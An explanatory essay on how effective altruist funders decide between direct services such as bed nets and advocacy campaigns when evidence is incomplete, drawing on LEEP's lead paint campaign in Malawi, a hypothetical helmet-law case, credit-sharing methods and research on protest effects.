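# How effective altruists decide whether to fund advocacy on incomplete evidence

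## The choice between direct service, advocacy and waiting

Effective altruism is a social movement and a field of research. Its members try to work out how to help others as much as possible with limited money and time, and then act on what they find. According to Giving What We Can's *What is effective altruism?*, staff of two organisations coined the name in 2012, when they founded the Centre for Effective Altruism. The two were Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities, and 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers. The movement's main concerns are global health and poverty, animal welfare, and threats to humanity's long-term future.

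In each of these areas a funder has to choose what kind of work to pay for. Direct service means giving people things they need, such as bed nets, vaccines or cash. Advocacy means trying to change what governments, companies or the public do, through lobbying, campaigns, protest or persuasion. Bed nets prevent a fairly predictable number of deaths, while a campaign for a new law may achieve far more or nothing. A funder who cannot tell which is better can also wait and gather evidence.

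Much of the movement's money passes through two American organisations. GiveWell, which two former hedge-fund employees founded in 2007, looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar and recommends them to donors. It raised $616 million and directed $427 million in the year to January 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025* (2026). Its four "Top Charities" provide bed nets, vitamin A supplements, preventive malaria medicine, and cash payments that encourage parents to vaccinate their children. GiveWell (2019) estimates, in a running tally last updated in October 2026, that the money it directed from 2009 to 2025 will prevent more than 430,000 deaths.

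Coefficient Giving began as a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It became independent in June 2017 under the name Open Philanthropy (GiveWell 2017) and took its present name in November 2025. By then it had helped Tuna and Moskovitz give away over $4 billion. It funds health programmes and a good deal of advocacy. Coefficient Giving (2025) counts among its successes campaigns that got companies to promise better conditions for farm animals, and groups that won looser housing rules in New York and California.

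### Why measured services came first

Effective altruists started from the observation that plausible ideas often fail. 80,000 Hours' *Building effective altruism* opens with Scared Straight, an American programme that took young offenders to meet prisoners in the hope of frightening them out of crime. Several studies found that it increased crime, and a state research institute estimated that it caused more than $200 of social harm for every dollar spent. Ninety per cent of the American education programmes that the Institute of Education Sciences evaluated had weak effects or none.

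In a randomised controlled trial, researchers assign people or villages by lot to receive a programme or go without it. This tends to even out all other differences between the two groups, including ones nobody has thought of, so researchers can attribute any gap in results to the programme. Joyce (2023) writes in *Assessing Evidence for Purposes of Effective Altruism* that effective altruists treat such trials as the gold standard. She objects that a trial establishes only that a programme worked where researchers tried it. Whether it will work elsewhere depends on local conditions that the trial does not identify.

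An evaluator who has trial results can calculate value for money with simple arithmetic. *Better vaguely right than precisely wrong in effective altruism* (Côté and Steuwer, 2022) describes the usual shortcut, which is to divide a programme's total benefit by its total cost and assume that the next dollar will do about as much as the last one. The assumption is reasonable for bed nets, since the thousandth net protects a family about as well as the one before it. GiveWell has said that it generally prefers to fund programmes with strong evidence of benefit over those with weak evidence that they might do much more good.

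### The institutional criticism and the replies

The most persistent criticism of effective altruism is that it treats the symptoms of poverty and leaves the causes alone. The political theorist Lechterman argues in *The Effective Altruist's Political Problem* (2020) that malaria and intestinal worms flourish where public health systems fail, and that some countries with similar climates and working institutions have no such epidemics. He attributes the neglect of causes partly to reliance on randomized trials. Researchers can randomly assign bed nets to villages, but they cannot assign citizens to different health systems or the world to a different trade regime. A donor who insists on trial evidence therefore rules out most institutional reform before comparing it with anything else. Crooked Timber's *On Shallow Ponds and Effective Altruism* (2024) restates the complaint, arguing that international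 and domestic rules partly cause the gap in wealth between donor and recipient, and that changing those rules takes collective political action, which individual giving leaves out.

The criticism has force even by effective altruists' own standards, because most of them care about expected value. The expected value of an action is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one-in-ten chance of preventing 500 deaths, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 50 deaths prevented, which is better than a grant that is certain to prevent 40. Lechterman thinks institutional reform is similar, in that it is unlikely to succeed but would do enormous good if it did. His example is China's agricultural reforms, which economists credit with lifting 800 million people out of poverty since the early 1980s. He also cites the philosopher Thomas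 Pogge's estimate that alterable features of global institutions deprive the world's poor of nearly $1 trillion a year. Private donations from rich countries to developing ones were $64 billion in 2014.

Those numbers show only how large the benefits of reform can be. China's own government carried out its reforms, and it does not follow that a foreign donor could have brought them about, or made them noticeably more likely, with any amount of money. A funder needs to know how much a particular grant would change the probability of reform, which is much harder to estimate.

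Côté and Steuwer argue that the benefits of political and social change tend to come in lumps. They imagine a farmer with a rock that takes two people to lift. One worker alone can't move it, so a farmer who judged the second worker by what the first achieved would never hire the second. Footbinding in China followed the same pattern. It lasted a thousand years, then ended within a generation once a large enough minority of families gave it up. An evaluator who had divided benefits by costs shortly before the collapse would have scored every campaign against it near zero. Laws also work this way, since a bill that falls one vote short protects nobody. In principle, a funder could estimate how close a campaign is to its tipping point, but the tipping point is usually unknown until someone reaches it, and evidence from other countries or customs may not apply.

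Defenders of effective altruism answer that donors should consider how likely an effort is to succeed. *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (Berkey, 2018) is the standard reply. In an interview with Knowledge at Wharton, a business-school publication, Berkey said that if millions of people were already committed to reforming global institutions, joining them might well be the best use of one's money. As things stand, he said, such efforts seem unlikely to succeed, while bed nets have a proven record. He borrows an analogy from the philosopher Jeff McMahan, who points out that nobody faults a doctor for treating wounded soldiers instead of working to abolish war. The analogy is an argument against sending all aid to root causes, which hardly any critic proposes.

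Freiman (2025), in *Is Effective Altruism Anti-political?*, challenges the milder demand that donors give at least something to reform. In Freiman's example, hundreds of children are drowning in a lake while the townspeople organise to fence it off. A volunteer can help with the fence or serve as a lifeguard. Freiman stipulates that the fence will have enough builders without this volunteer, or too few even with one more. The volunteer should clearly pull children out of the water. This conclusion depends on the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the volunteer or, in a donor's case, without the grant or campaign. If the fence would have been built anyway, the volunteer would save nobody by working on it, however many lives the fence saves.

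Freiman's conclusion depends largely on that stipulation, however. Suppose the volunteer has a one-in-a-thousand chance of deciding whether the fence gets built, and the fence would save 5,000 children. Helping to build it then saves five children in expectation, about as many as Freiman's lifeguard saves. A donor making a large grant to a small, underfunded campaign is also more likely to make a difference than one more volunteer or voter among thousands. Freiman accepts that political reform will occasionally be the best thing an individual can fund. For campaigns that need many donors at once, he proposes that each donor pledge money that goes to the campaign only if pledges reach the required total, and is otherwise returned with a small bonus. Donors then don't have to trust each other to contribute, but somebody still has to know how much the campaign needs.

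The two sides disagree mainly about who has to produce evidence. Freiman counts 200,000 expected lives saved through GiveWell for $2 billion. He holds that radical critics must show that the money would have done more good as political action, and that their claim is conjecture until they do. Côté and Steuwer reply to this kind of challenge that a test which almost always fails to register one type of programme cannot show that the other type is better. They seem right about that, but their argument does not show that advocacy is better either, since a campaign that evaluators cannot measure may be superb or worthless. Côté and Steuwer themselves conclude only that donors may permissibly support either kind of work.

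Little of this criticism applies to effective altruism's principles. 80,000 Hours concedes that the success of advocacy is hard to measure, but writes that the movement seeks the best expected results and does not confine itself to approaches with hard empirical evidence. Broi, in *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, accordingly directs his version of the criticism at the movement's methods. Practice has also changed. In the year to January 2026, GiveWell for the first time directed most of its money (71 per cent) to programmes outside its Top Charities, and it now lists promoting policy change among the purposes of such grants. This is weaker evidence of a turn towards advocacy than it may appear, because GiveWell attributes the shift to its Top Charities' funding needs that year, and much of the money still paid for direct services such as safe water and treatment for malnutrition.

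### The political problems of advocacy

Lechterman disagrees with other critics here because he thinks moving from assistance to advocacy would create two problems of its own.

Effective altruists who start funding politics may keep their old preference for what they can measure. The philosopher Peter Singer, whose ideas helped to inspire the movement, offers the example of an Oxfam campaign that persuaded Ghana's government to spend oil revenue on small farmers. He put the campaign's one-year return at 580 per cent by comparing its cost with the rise in agricultural spending. Lechterman points out that such a return would mean little if the next budget reversed the policy. He adds that Oxfam succeeded because it had spent decades building expertise and local partnerships, and that no donor who audited each campaign separately would have paid for that work. Lechterman draws on the political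 scientist Steven Teles, who argues that American conservatives gained ground because their funders built up organisations and tolerated losses, while liberal funders from the 1970s to the 2000s wanted measurable results. If these arguments are right, the funder's decision is harder still, because a campaign may have been worth funding even if it failed, and its gains may not last if it succeeded.

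The other problem is that wealthy donors can unfairly drown out opponents who have less money. Lechterman warns of this using the example of American school reform. The Gates, Broad and Walton foundations spent nearly two decades promoting choice, competition and performance-based evaluation, although surveys found that ordinary citizens were much less keen on market-oriented reforms than the wealthy were. The worry grows when donors campaign abroad, because the people who must live under the new rules are the least able to answer back. Estimates of lives saved can't settle this objection, because it applies even if a campaign succeeds and does a great deal of good.

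To get around this, he suggests that donors could pay for affected people to campaign for themselves, or restrict their own campaigning to causes where it offsets some other powerful interest, such as tobacco marketing in developing countries. Both options have problems. Outside money can damage a grassroots movement's legitimacy, and local elites can capture projects meant for the poor.

### Effects and kinds of uncertainty

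A campaign's first-order effect is the change it seeks, along with that change's effect on the people it aims to help. If a campaign wins a ban on lead paint, the first-order effect is that fewer children swallow lead. A knock-on effect, or higher-order effect, is any further consequence, intended or not. The same campaign might train activists who later win a clean-air law. Direct service also has knock-on effects. Lechterman and other critics fear that free health care from charities relieves governments of the pressure to provide their own. Wiblin (2016), then at 80,000 Hours, argued in a talk on the long-term consequences of people's actions that indirect effects are very important and very hard to estimate. Some philosophers conclude that nobody can compare two actions' total consequences at all, a predicament they call cluelessness.

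Funders also face different degrees of uncertainty. Under risk, the probabilities are known. If an urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black, the chance of drawing red is one half. Under ambiguity, the evidence does not determine the probabilities, as when an urn holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. Daniel Ellsberg argued in 1961 that many people would rather bet on the first urn whichever colour wins, and Côté and Steuwer see the same aversion to ambiguity in GiveWell's preference for strong evidence. Deep uncertainty is severe ambiguity, usually with some relevant possibilities that nobody has thought of, just as someone listing the future effects of the motor car in 1900 would have missed many of them.

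A well-tested health programme is near the risk end of this range. A political campaign involves a good deal of ambiguity because no two countries, bills or legislatures are alike, and its consequences fifty years later are subject to deep uncertainty.

### The helmet-law case

In a hypothetical case, a donor has $1 million and could fund a direct service, such as a bed-net programme, that prevents one death for every $5,000. The full sum would prevent 200 deaths. Any other use of the money has to do at least as much good per dollar.

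The alternative is a campaign for a motorcycle helmet law in a country without one. If the campaign succeeds and riders comply, the direct effect is fewer road deaths. But the campaign may fail, or the legislature might have passed the law anyway. The campaign also raises Lechterman's question of fairness, because riders who had no say in the donor's decision would have to buy the helmets and pay the fines.

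The donor's third option is to spend $100,000 on a study of the campaign's prospects and then choose where to put the remaining $900,000. The study costs as much as preventing 20 deaths through direct service, so it is worth buying only if its findings could change the donor's mind. All these figures are illustrative, and the estimate for the campaign will change at each later step as the donor corrects the first guess and allows for what it left out.

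## Estimating what a campaign achieves

To compare a campaign with bed nets, a donor must measure both in the same units, such as deaths prevented per dollar. Evaluators usually estimate the parts of a campaign's direct effect separately, then multiply them. For a campaign to pass a new law, they estimate how much it raises the chance of success, how many years sooner the law takes effect, how much good the law would do each year if everybody obeyed it, and what share of people will obey it.

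Suppose the $1 million helmet campaign has a 20 per cent chance of bringing the law forward by five years. Full compliance would prevent 1,000 deaths a year, and the donor expects 50 per cent. The first estimate is then:

0.20 × 5 years × 1,000 deaths a year × 0.50 = 500 deaths prevented

That comes to $2,000 per death, while direct service would prevent 200 deaths at $5,000 each.

The 20 per cent is the difference the campaign makes, which may be much smaller than the chance that the law passes. If the legislature had a 30 per cent chance of acting anyway and the campaign raised it to 50 per cent, the donor should still enter 20 per cent. The donor also counts only the lives the law saves in the first five years, because he or she assumes that the legislature would have passed it by then without the campaign.

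With the other numbers fixed, the campaign would still match direct service if its chance of success were only 8 per cent, if it brought the law forward by only two years, or if only 20 per cent of riders complied. So the campaign can still be the better choice even if the donor is badly wrong about one number. Moderate errors in several numbers are more dangerous because they multiply. If the chance, the years and the compliance are each 30 per cent lower than the donor thinks, the campaign prevents about 170 deaths and direct service is better.

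The estimate also leaves out what the government would spend on enforcement. If enforcing the law cost $400,000 a year, a 20 per cent chance of five extra years of enforcement would add $400,000 to the expected cost. An evaluator might count half of that, assuming the government would otherwise have spent the money on something less useful. The cost per death prevented would then rise from $2,000 to $2,400.

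The chance of winning is usually the hardest number to estimate. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Assessing Advocacy* offers funders a framework of nine conditions, from effective champions to favourable timing, to use alongside expert judgement. The framework may help a funder compare two campaigns' prospects, but someone still has to turn that comparison into a probability.

### Lead paint in Malawi

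The Lead Exposure Elimination Project (LEEP), a charity founded in 2020, campaigns against lead in paint, which damages children's brains and later their hearts and kidneys. In late 2020 it tested the main paint brands on sale in Malawi and found high levels of lead. Malawi already had a mandatory limit, but the Bureau of Standards had never enforced it because, officials said, nobody knew that local paint contained lead. The Bureau called the results a "wake-up call" and agreed to start monitoring paint.

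LEEP (2021) then estimated what the campaign would achieve per dollar, measuring the benefit in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs) averted. One DALY is a year of healthy life lost to early death, illness or disability. Lead also lowers people's earnings, so LEEP converted lost income into "DALY-equivalents" by counting 2.8 years of income as one healthy year, a rate it took from GiveWell.

The model compares a future in which Malawi enforces its limit after one year because of LEEP with one in which enforcement starts after nine. About 3.4 million children in Malawi have lead poisoning, and LEEP divided this number by 18 years of childhood to get roughly 190,000 new cases a year. It attributed 20 per cent of these, or about 38,000, to paint. It expected a quarter of the market to comply in the first year of enforcement, half in the second and all of it by the fifteenth. The benefits still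 build up slowly, because LEEP assumed that people repaint or replace the average home only once in 50 years.

LEEP based its estimate of the harm to health on the Global Burden of Disease Study, an international effort to estimate what makes people ill. It based its estimate of lost earnings on a 2013 study by Attina and Trasande, but halved their figure because it thought they had overstated how much a point of IQ adds to a person's pay. It assumed an 80 per cent chance that Malawi would enforce the limit, and discounted future costs and benefits by 4 per cent a year.

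In a January 2022 account, LEEP estimated that the campaign would avert about 43,000 DALY-equivalents over 20 years for about $590,000. LEEP would spend $80,000 a year for five years, and the government would spend $75,000 a year for eight years. LEEP counted the government's costs at half their value. Higher incomes make up roughly 80 per cent of the benefit. Without them, the same money would avert about 8,000 DALYs, at around $74 each.

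LEEP estimated a cost of $11 per DALY-equivalent using its best guess for every input. It also ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which calculates the cost thousands of times, each time drawing a value for every uncertain input from a plausible range. The median result was $14 and the mean $18, and 90 per cent of results fell between $6 and $47. LEEP then changed its assumptions one at a time to see how much each change affected the median.

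| Assumption | LEEP's value | Alternative | Cost per DALY-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of lead exposure that comes from paint | 20% | 5% | $48 |
| Share of lead exposure that comes from paint | 20% | 35% | $7 |
| Years by which enforcement came sooner | 8 | 4 | $21 |
| Years by which enforcement came sooner | 8 | 12 | $12 |
| Compliance in the second year | 50% | 25% | $17 |
| Portion of the published income loss counted | 50% | 25% | $23 |
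| Annual discount rate | 4% | 7.5% | $34 |

The estimate of a campaign's effect depends most on the share of lead exposure that comes from paint, and LEEP had almost no evidence for that share. It found a figure of 70 per cent for the United States after the end of leaded petrol but none for any poor country, and it lowered the American figure to 20 per cent. It gave a range of 4 to 60 per cent.

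Several of these assumptions could be too optimistic at once. If paint causes 5 per cent of exposure, enforcement came only four years sooner and the income loss is half what LEEP assumed, the cost rises to very roughly $120 per DALY-equivalent. That is still far below the $836 that LEEP calculated for GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor people. Beating GiveDirectly is a fairly weak test, since GiveWell no longer lists it among its Top Charities, but the campaign would fail it only if LEEP had made little or no difference to what Malawi did.

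LEEP measured few of the model's inputs itself. It tested the paint, and the Bureau told it, in conversation and in writing, that enforcement would begin. It took the number of poisoned children and the harm done to them from other researchers' models. LEEP called the eight years "a guess", based on the Bureau's ignorance of the problem and the fact that LEEP knew of nobody else working on it.

The 80 per cent should also be treated with care, because LEEP chose it after the Bureau had agreed to act. A funder deciding in early 2020 would have had to allow for the chance that the tests would find no lead, or that the Bureau would do nothing. In Botswana, for example, household solvent-based paints did not appear to contain high levels of lead, according to LEEP's *Study Results*, and the charity turned to other countries. The Malawi campaign was also easy in some respects, since it needed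 no new law and had only a handful of manufacturers to persuade. The helmet campaign, by contrast, would have to get a bill through a legislature.

### What later tests found

In September 2023 LEEP and the Bureau bought 20 cans of household paint in Blantyre and tested them. LEEP's *Malawi follow-up study results* put the market share of brands selling lead paint at 24 per cent, down from 67 per cent in 2021, a fall of 64 per cent and somewhat more than the 53 per cent LEEP had projected. Most of the fall came from Rainbow Paints, which has about 45 per cent of the market and had switched to lead-free ingredients.

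The market shares are rough, because LEEP estimated them from conversations with manufacturers and shopkeepers. When it compared only the paints it had tested in both years, the proportion with detectable lead fell less, from 60 to 33 per cent, and a few paints had become worse, including one brand's yellow, which went from 760 parts per million to 9,600. Coefficient Giving's *Lead exposure poses a critical health challenge* uses a different measure, the proportion of consumer paint with high lead levels, which fell from 53 to 33 per cent. The market-share figure probably best reflects children's exposure, because it gives more weight to the paints people buy most, but it's also the one that depends on guesswork about sales.

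More recent results are mixed. LEEP's *2025 in Review* (2026) reports that brands still using lead-based ingredients have 4 per cent of the market, down from 89 per cent in 2021. LEEP's earlier report had 67 per cent of the market selling lead paint that year, so the baseline depends on the measure. But brands with 48 per cent of the market now exceed the recommended limit, up from 35 per cent in 2024, because two large manufacturers have a contamination problem. Their paints exceed the limit by 10 to 100 parts per million, whereas paints in 2021 exceeded it by thousands. An evaluator who counted violations would conclude that the campaign's results were getting worse, although the paint contains far less lead than in 2021.

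These tests are good evidence about compliance, which LEEP previously had to assume. They don't improve the model's weakest numbers, though. LEEP tested paint, not children's blood, so it still doesn't know how much of the children's lead exposure came from paint. Testing Malawian paint also can't show when the Bureau would have acted without LEEP.

LEEP (2024) presents a newer model covering 13 countries. It multiplies the harm that living in a home with lead paint does to an average child by the number of children who will avoid it. The estimated cost is $4.49 per DALY-equivalent, with a 90 per cent interval of $0.78 to $12.93. Most of this estimate is a forecast, because enforcement had not begun in most of the 13 countries. Staff based the input ranges on their intuitive sense of their own uncertainty, and LEEP warns that the final interval leaves out the possibility that the model's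 structure is wrong. The interval is narrower in dollars than the one for Malawi, but for these reasons a funder shouldn't infer that LEEP has learned much more about what its campaigns cause.

### Deciding who deserves the credit

In Malawi, one charity took up a problem that apparently nobody else was working on, and officials told the charity why they had acted. Most campaigns involve more groups. Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, a former policy director at a large foundation, argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review in 2011 that no successful advocacy effort is the work of a single organisation, even if many groups claim to have been decisive.

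Teles and Schmitt compare two American campaigns. Supporters of health-care reform spent hundreds of millions of dollars over decades on research, coalitions and grassroots organising, and in 2010 Congress passed the Affordable Care Act. Supporters of cap and trade, a system of tradable permits for carbon emissions, ran a similar campaign for more than a decade, with business support and an Oscar-winning film, but their bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt think the difference may have been mainly luck. If so, comparing the campaigns' tactics would explain little about why only one succeeded.

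Teles and Schmitt therefore advise funders to stop trying to score individual projects. A funder should look at how well an organisation adapts and whether others in its field listen to it, and should judge its own grants as a whole over many years. This is sensible for a foundation with dozens of grants, but less helpful to the helmet donor, who has one campaign to consider and must put a number on its chances. That number should probably be low, because Teles and Schmitt observe that even the best-designed and best-funded campaigns in American politics usually fail.

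Even the people running a campaign may be unable to tell whether it worked. joshcmorrison (2023), in *joshcmorrison's Quick takes*, gives an example from the advocacy group 1Day Sooner. The group believed that the World Health Organization was being slow to prequalify the R21 malaria vaccine, which was required before countries could roll it out. It publicly called for a timetable and got journalists to ask about the delay. The approval came a few days before Christmas, earlier than the group expected, but the group has no idea whether its campaign made any difference. In an earlier campaign to reimburse kidney donors, joshcmorrison had seen some of the government's text in advance and was fairly confident of having had an effect.

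Evaluators can ask other people about an organisation's role. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, ranks these witnesses by what they know and what they stand to gain, in a document that James Özden quotes in the same discussion. The best witnesses are well-informed people with a reason to play down the organisation's role, such as people at a rival group. Well-informed people with no reason to mislead, such as civil servants who worked on the policy, rank second. Campaign partners rank below them because they have a motive to exaggerate, and people who know little about what happened rank last.

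The ranking works better for praise than for criticism. An evaluator learns a lot if a rival admits that a campaign was decisive, but a rival who calls it useless may be saying so out of rivalry. Civil servants aren't always neutral either. As joshcmorrison points out, decision-makers often have an incentive to flatter advocates, and may not know whether they would have acted anyway.

LEEP's evidence from Malawi holds up fairly well by this standard. The Bureau's director of testing said that monitoring began because of the paint study. The Bureau has since become LEEP's partner, and Rainbow Paints, which publicly thanked LEEP, gets good publicity from its switch, so neither is a fully reliable source. But even before the study, when there was no success to credit to LEEP, the Bureau had indicated that it wouldn't act without evidence of a problem. Malawi therefore probably needed a study,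 though the Bureau has no special knowledge of whether somebody else would have done one within eight years.

Historical case studies are another source of evidence. Karnofsky examines the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's fight against smoking, which began in 1991, in *The Track Record of Policy-Oriented Philanthropy*, an early survey for GiveWell. The foundation paid for research, trained researchers, set up a national campaign group and indirectly supported lobbying in the states. It spent about $700 million, and its own evaluation estimated that between 5.3 and 14.2 million fewer people smoked as a result. Using a middle figure of 10 million, Karnofsky calculates a cost of $70 for each person who did not smoke because of the campaign. If each of those people gained several years of life, the campaign's cost-effectiveness would rival that of GiveWell's best charities of the time.

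He had not checked the numbers and offered them only as an illustration. They also depend on giving the foundation full credit for those 10 million people. If it deserved a tenth of the credit, and others fighting tobacco at the time deserved the rest, the cost would be $700 per person. Little changed in policy or smoking rates until after 1996, so an evaluator would also have to work out which grants, made over several years and in many states, had mattered.

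### Double counting and hindsight

When several groups each claim full credit for a shared victory, their claims can add up to far more than the groups achieved together. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives a simple example. Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. If they choose the joint project, each can truthfully say that the 15 units would not have happened without their money, so between them they claim 30. If both try to maximise their own counterfactual impact, they will also choose the joint project over the separate ones, which would have done 20 units of good in total.

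The helmet donor could make the same mistake. Suppose the campaign needs $1 million from each of three foundations and will achieve nothing unless all three contribute. Each foundation calculates that its money prevents 500 deaths, far more than the 200 it could prevent by funding bed nets. But together they would spend $3 million to prevent 500 deaths, when bed nets would prevent 600 for the same money.

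Sempere proposes dividing credit by the Shapley value, a method from game theory. The evaluator considers every order in which the contributors could join and averages what each one adds across those orders. Alice adds nothing if she joins first and 15 if she joins second, so her share is 7.5, and so is Bob's. The shares always add up to the actual total. Each of the three foundations would get credit for preventing about 167 deaths, fewer than the 200 it could prevent with bed nets, so it would buy bed nets.

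Dividing credit by Shapley value works well when contributors are planning together or reporting results, but it can go wrong if some of them have already paid. If two foundations have spent their money and can't get it back, the third foundation's $1 million decides whether the campaign prevents 500 deaths or none. The third foundation should pay, even though its Shapley share is still only 167 deaths prevented. A donor therefore needs to know which contributions are already fixed and which depend on its own decision, but campaigns don't always disclose this.

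Counterfactual claims can also be too low. If either of two campaigns would have won the helmet law alone, removing one of them would not have changed the outcome, so an evaluator who added up their separate effects would get zero. A donor may also replace another funder. If a foundation was ready to pay for the whole helmet campaign, the donor's $1 million doesn't change the law's chances but frees the foundation to spend its money elsewhere, so the donor achieves whatever good that other spending does.

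LEEP's *2024 in Review* describes a July 2023 grant from LEEP to SRADev Nigeria, a local group, for meetings and a workshop on lead paint. Nigeria's lead paint regulation became enforceable in March 2024, and LEEP attributes the regulation to that project. LEEP, SRADev and the Nigerian officials who wrote the rule could all reasonably believe that it would not have happened without them. A funder that supports both charities should avoid counting the benefit to Nigeria's children twice.

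Hindsight inflates the figures further. In Firetail's *A shield not a sword*, Teles looks back on the 2011 article and says that people almost always read too much into political success, because a group that won may have had a terrible strategy and got lucky. He compares advocacy to Russian roulette with 20,000 chambers, where an advocate has to have the bullet ready but whether it fires on a given day is mostly chance.

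The helmet example shows how large the error can be. Imagine ten countries with identical $1 million campaigns, each of which raises the chance of a law from 30 to 50 per cent. On average, five countries pass the law, and three of them would have done so anyway. An evaluator who visits only those five and credits each campaign with preventing 500 deaths a year for five years will report 2,500 deaths prevented per campaign, or $400 per death. The campaigns made the difference in only two countries, so they prevented 5,000 deaths for $10 million, or $2,000 per death. Ignoring the countries where the law failed doubled the apparent value for money, and crediting the campaigns with laws that would have passed anyway multiplied it by a further two and a half.

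To avoid this, the donor would need a record of all comparable campaigns, including the failures. Karnofsky looked for one that covered policy philanthropy in general, and asked Teles, Schmitt and the political scientist Frank Baumgartner where to find it. He concluded that nobody had systematically studied a large number of such efforts, and that the most he could hope for was case studies of particular policy changes.

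## Judging the evidence that advocacy works

Because nobody has compiled a full record of past campaigns, a donor has to rely on studies of particular tactics, such as marches, canvassing and briefings for officials. Some of these studies are very good, but researchers almost never follow a campaign from the money spent to the lives saved. They test one or two of the steps in between. In the helmet case, the campaign has to get attention, the attention has to change opinions, legislators have to respond to public opinion or to lobbying, the law has to pass sooner than it otherwise would, and riders have to obey it.

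A hypothetical trial shows how strong evidence can still be incomplete. Researchers pick 100 of 200 towns at random and run radio advertisements about helmets there. A month later, support for a helmet law is four points higher in those towns than in the rest. The design is sound and the difference is probably real. But support is only a proxy, an easily measured stand-in for what the donor cares about. A month is also short when a bill may take years, and legislators in the donor's country may care less about public opinion than legislators where the trial took place. If the researchers used 2,000 towns, they could measure the difference in support more precisely, but the donor would learn nothing more about the legislature.

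### Protest and the weather

Most research on protest compares places that had many protests with places that had few. Climate Emergency Fund, which funds climate protest, cites one such study in its *Review of Impacts of Climate and Environmental Protest* (2026). In that 2018 study, Muñoz and colleagues found that American states with more frequent climate protests had lower carbon dioxide emissions between 1990 and 2007, after allowing for residents' ideology, while the number of environmental lobbying organisations made no significant difference. Researchers can only control for differences they have measured, so these results don't establish that protest reduces emissions or that lobbying fails to. People may protest more where voters and officials already want to cut emissions, and lobbyists may gather where cutting them is hardest.

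Researchers can use rain to get around this problem. Fewer people turn out for a rally when it rains, and whether a given county gets more rain than usual on a given day is close to random. They can compare counties where it rained on the day of a national protest with counties that stayed dry. If the two groups later vote differently, the protest is the likely reason. This is a natural experiment, in which chance assigns the groups instead of researchers assigning them, as in a trial.

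*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) applied the method to the Tea Party, a conservative American movement that began with rallies across the country on 15 April 2009. Across 2,758 counties, rain on that day lowered the Republican share of the vote in the 2010 midterm elections by 1.55 percentage points. The standard error was 0.69 points, and the true value usually lies within about two standard errors of the estimate. Where the weather had been good, the local movement grew stronger and members of Congress later voted more conservatively. Few studies of protest measure its effect on what legislators do.

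The main technical worry is that neighbouring counties get the same weather, so 2,758 counties provide far fewer than 2,758 independent observations. A researcher who ignores this will be too confident in the result. To check, Madestam and colleagues ran the same analysis on dates without rallies between 1980 and 2008, and none produced as large an effect. As expected, rain on the day of the rallies also did not predict votes in 2008, before the movement existed.

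Hungerman and Moorthy (2023) traced the effects of the first Earth Day, on 22 April 1970, much further. They found that counties where it rained that day had more birth defects a decade later. Rain on other days that spring had no such effect. People who were under 20 at the time were also less likely to support environmental spending later if it had rained where they lived. The evidence that the marches reduced pollution is weaker. If they prevented birth defects this way, pollution should have fallen more in dry counties, but of five pollutants only carbon monoxide showed a clear change, and two changed slightly in the wrong direction.

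In 2025 a critical reviewer of the research on protests excluded all the observational studies and kept only the five natural experiments, all of them American. The reviewer was 90 per cent confident that protests work in certain contexts, but thought it unclear how far the results apply to others. All the peaceful protests in the sample were large, nationwide and within the range of mainstream opinion. The reviewer also disclosed having donated to a group that organises protests, and would have preferred to find that they work.

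The evidence behind the 90 per cent is weaker than the figure suggests. Only two of the studies, on the Tea Party and the 2017 Women's March, provided comparable figures for votes per protester. Pooled, they imply that when an extra 1 per cent of the population joins a protest, the favoured side's vote share rises by about 12 points, with a standard error of 4. Only part of the population votes, so this comes to fewer than 12 votes per protester, but it is hard to believe that one more person in a crowd wins even several. More likely, a well-attended rally leaves behind a stronger local organisation that wins votes for months, so a donor who paid to bus in extra marchers shouldn't expect each one to add several votes.

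To allow for unpublished failures, the reviewer then assumed that for each study there was an unpublished one that had found no effect. The pooled effect fell to 6.4 points, still with a standard error of 4, so it was no longer clearly different from zero. The reviewer described this test as deliberately conservative, but it takes only two such unpublished studies to make the result doubtful.

The reviewer also checked an earlier literature review by Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements. The group had strong confidence that protests can achieve their aims in North America and Western Europe, and medium confidence that they can shift votes by 2 to 5 per cent. The reviewer thought these ratings were fair, although "strong" could reasonably have been "medium". The reviewer also found that the group had several times treated a correlation as proof of cause. The group rated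 the evidence low on whether protests influence policy, change policymakers' beliefs, work in the Global South or have lasting effects. The natural experiments did not raise those low ratings, which cover nearly everything a helmet campaign in a poor country would depend on.

A commenter on Social Change Lab's report *Protest movements* objected that it had graded evidence by counting the studies in favour of each conclusion. With enough studies, that method would support any conclusion, because about one in twenty tests of a useless tactic will look successful by chance. The commenter later accepted that this and two other objections came from unclear wording in the report, but still considered its conclusions overconfident.

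Overconfidence matters most when someone uses such evidence to estimate cost-effectiveness. Social Change Lab's *Initial research on social movements & protest* cites a preliminary estimate that Extinction Rebellion, a climate protest group, may have prevented 16 tons of greenhouse gas emissions for every pound spent. That would make it twelve times as effective as the Clean Air Task Force, the climate charity that effective altruists most recommended at the time. Social Change Lab called the estimate far from conclusive. Any such estimate depends on how much protest changes policy, and even Social Change Lab considers the evidence for that link weak.

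### Ordinary protests

Researchers tend to study famous movements, which often became famous because they succeeded. Gethin and Pons (2024), in *Social Movements and Public Opinion in the United States*, avoided this bias by starting from a database of nearly every American protest between 2017 and 2022, about 110,000 events. They identified 14 waves of protest, on subjects from gun control to climate change, and tracked tweets, Google searches and several large surveys, including one of nearly 500,000 people. They looked for sudden national changes when each wave began and compared counties with and without protests.

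Tweets and searches on the subject of the American protests jumped, but they fell back to normal within about ten days. Opinions hardly moved, and Gethin and Pons could rule out changes in policy views of more than one percentage point by comparing counties. Climate Emergency Fund lists a surge of online searches in 46 countries among the achievements of the 2019 school strikes for the climate, but the American data are a reason to give such surges little weight.

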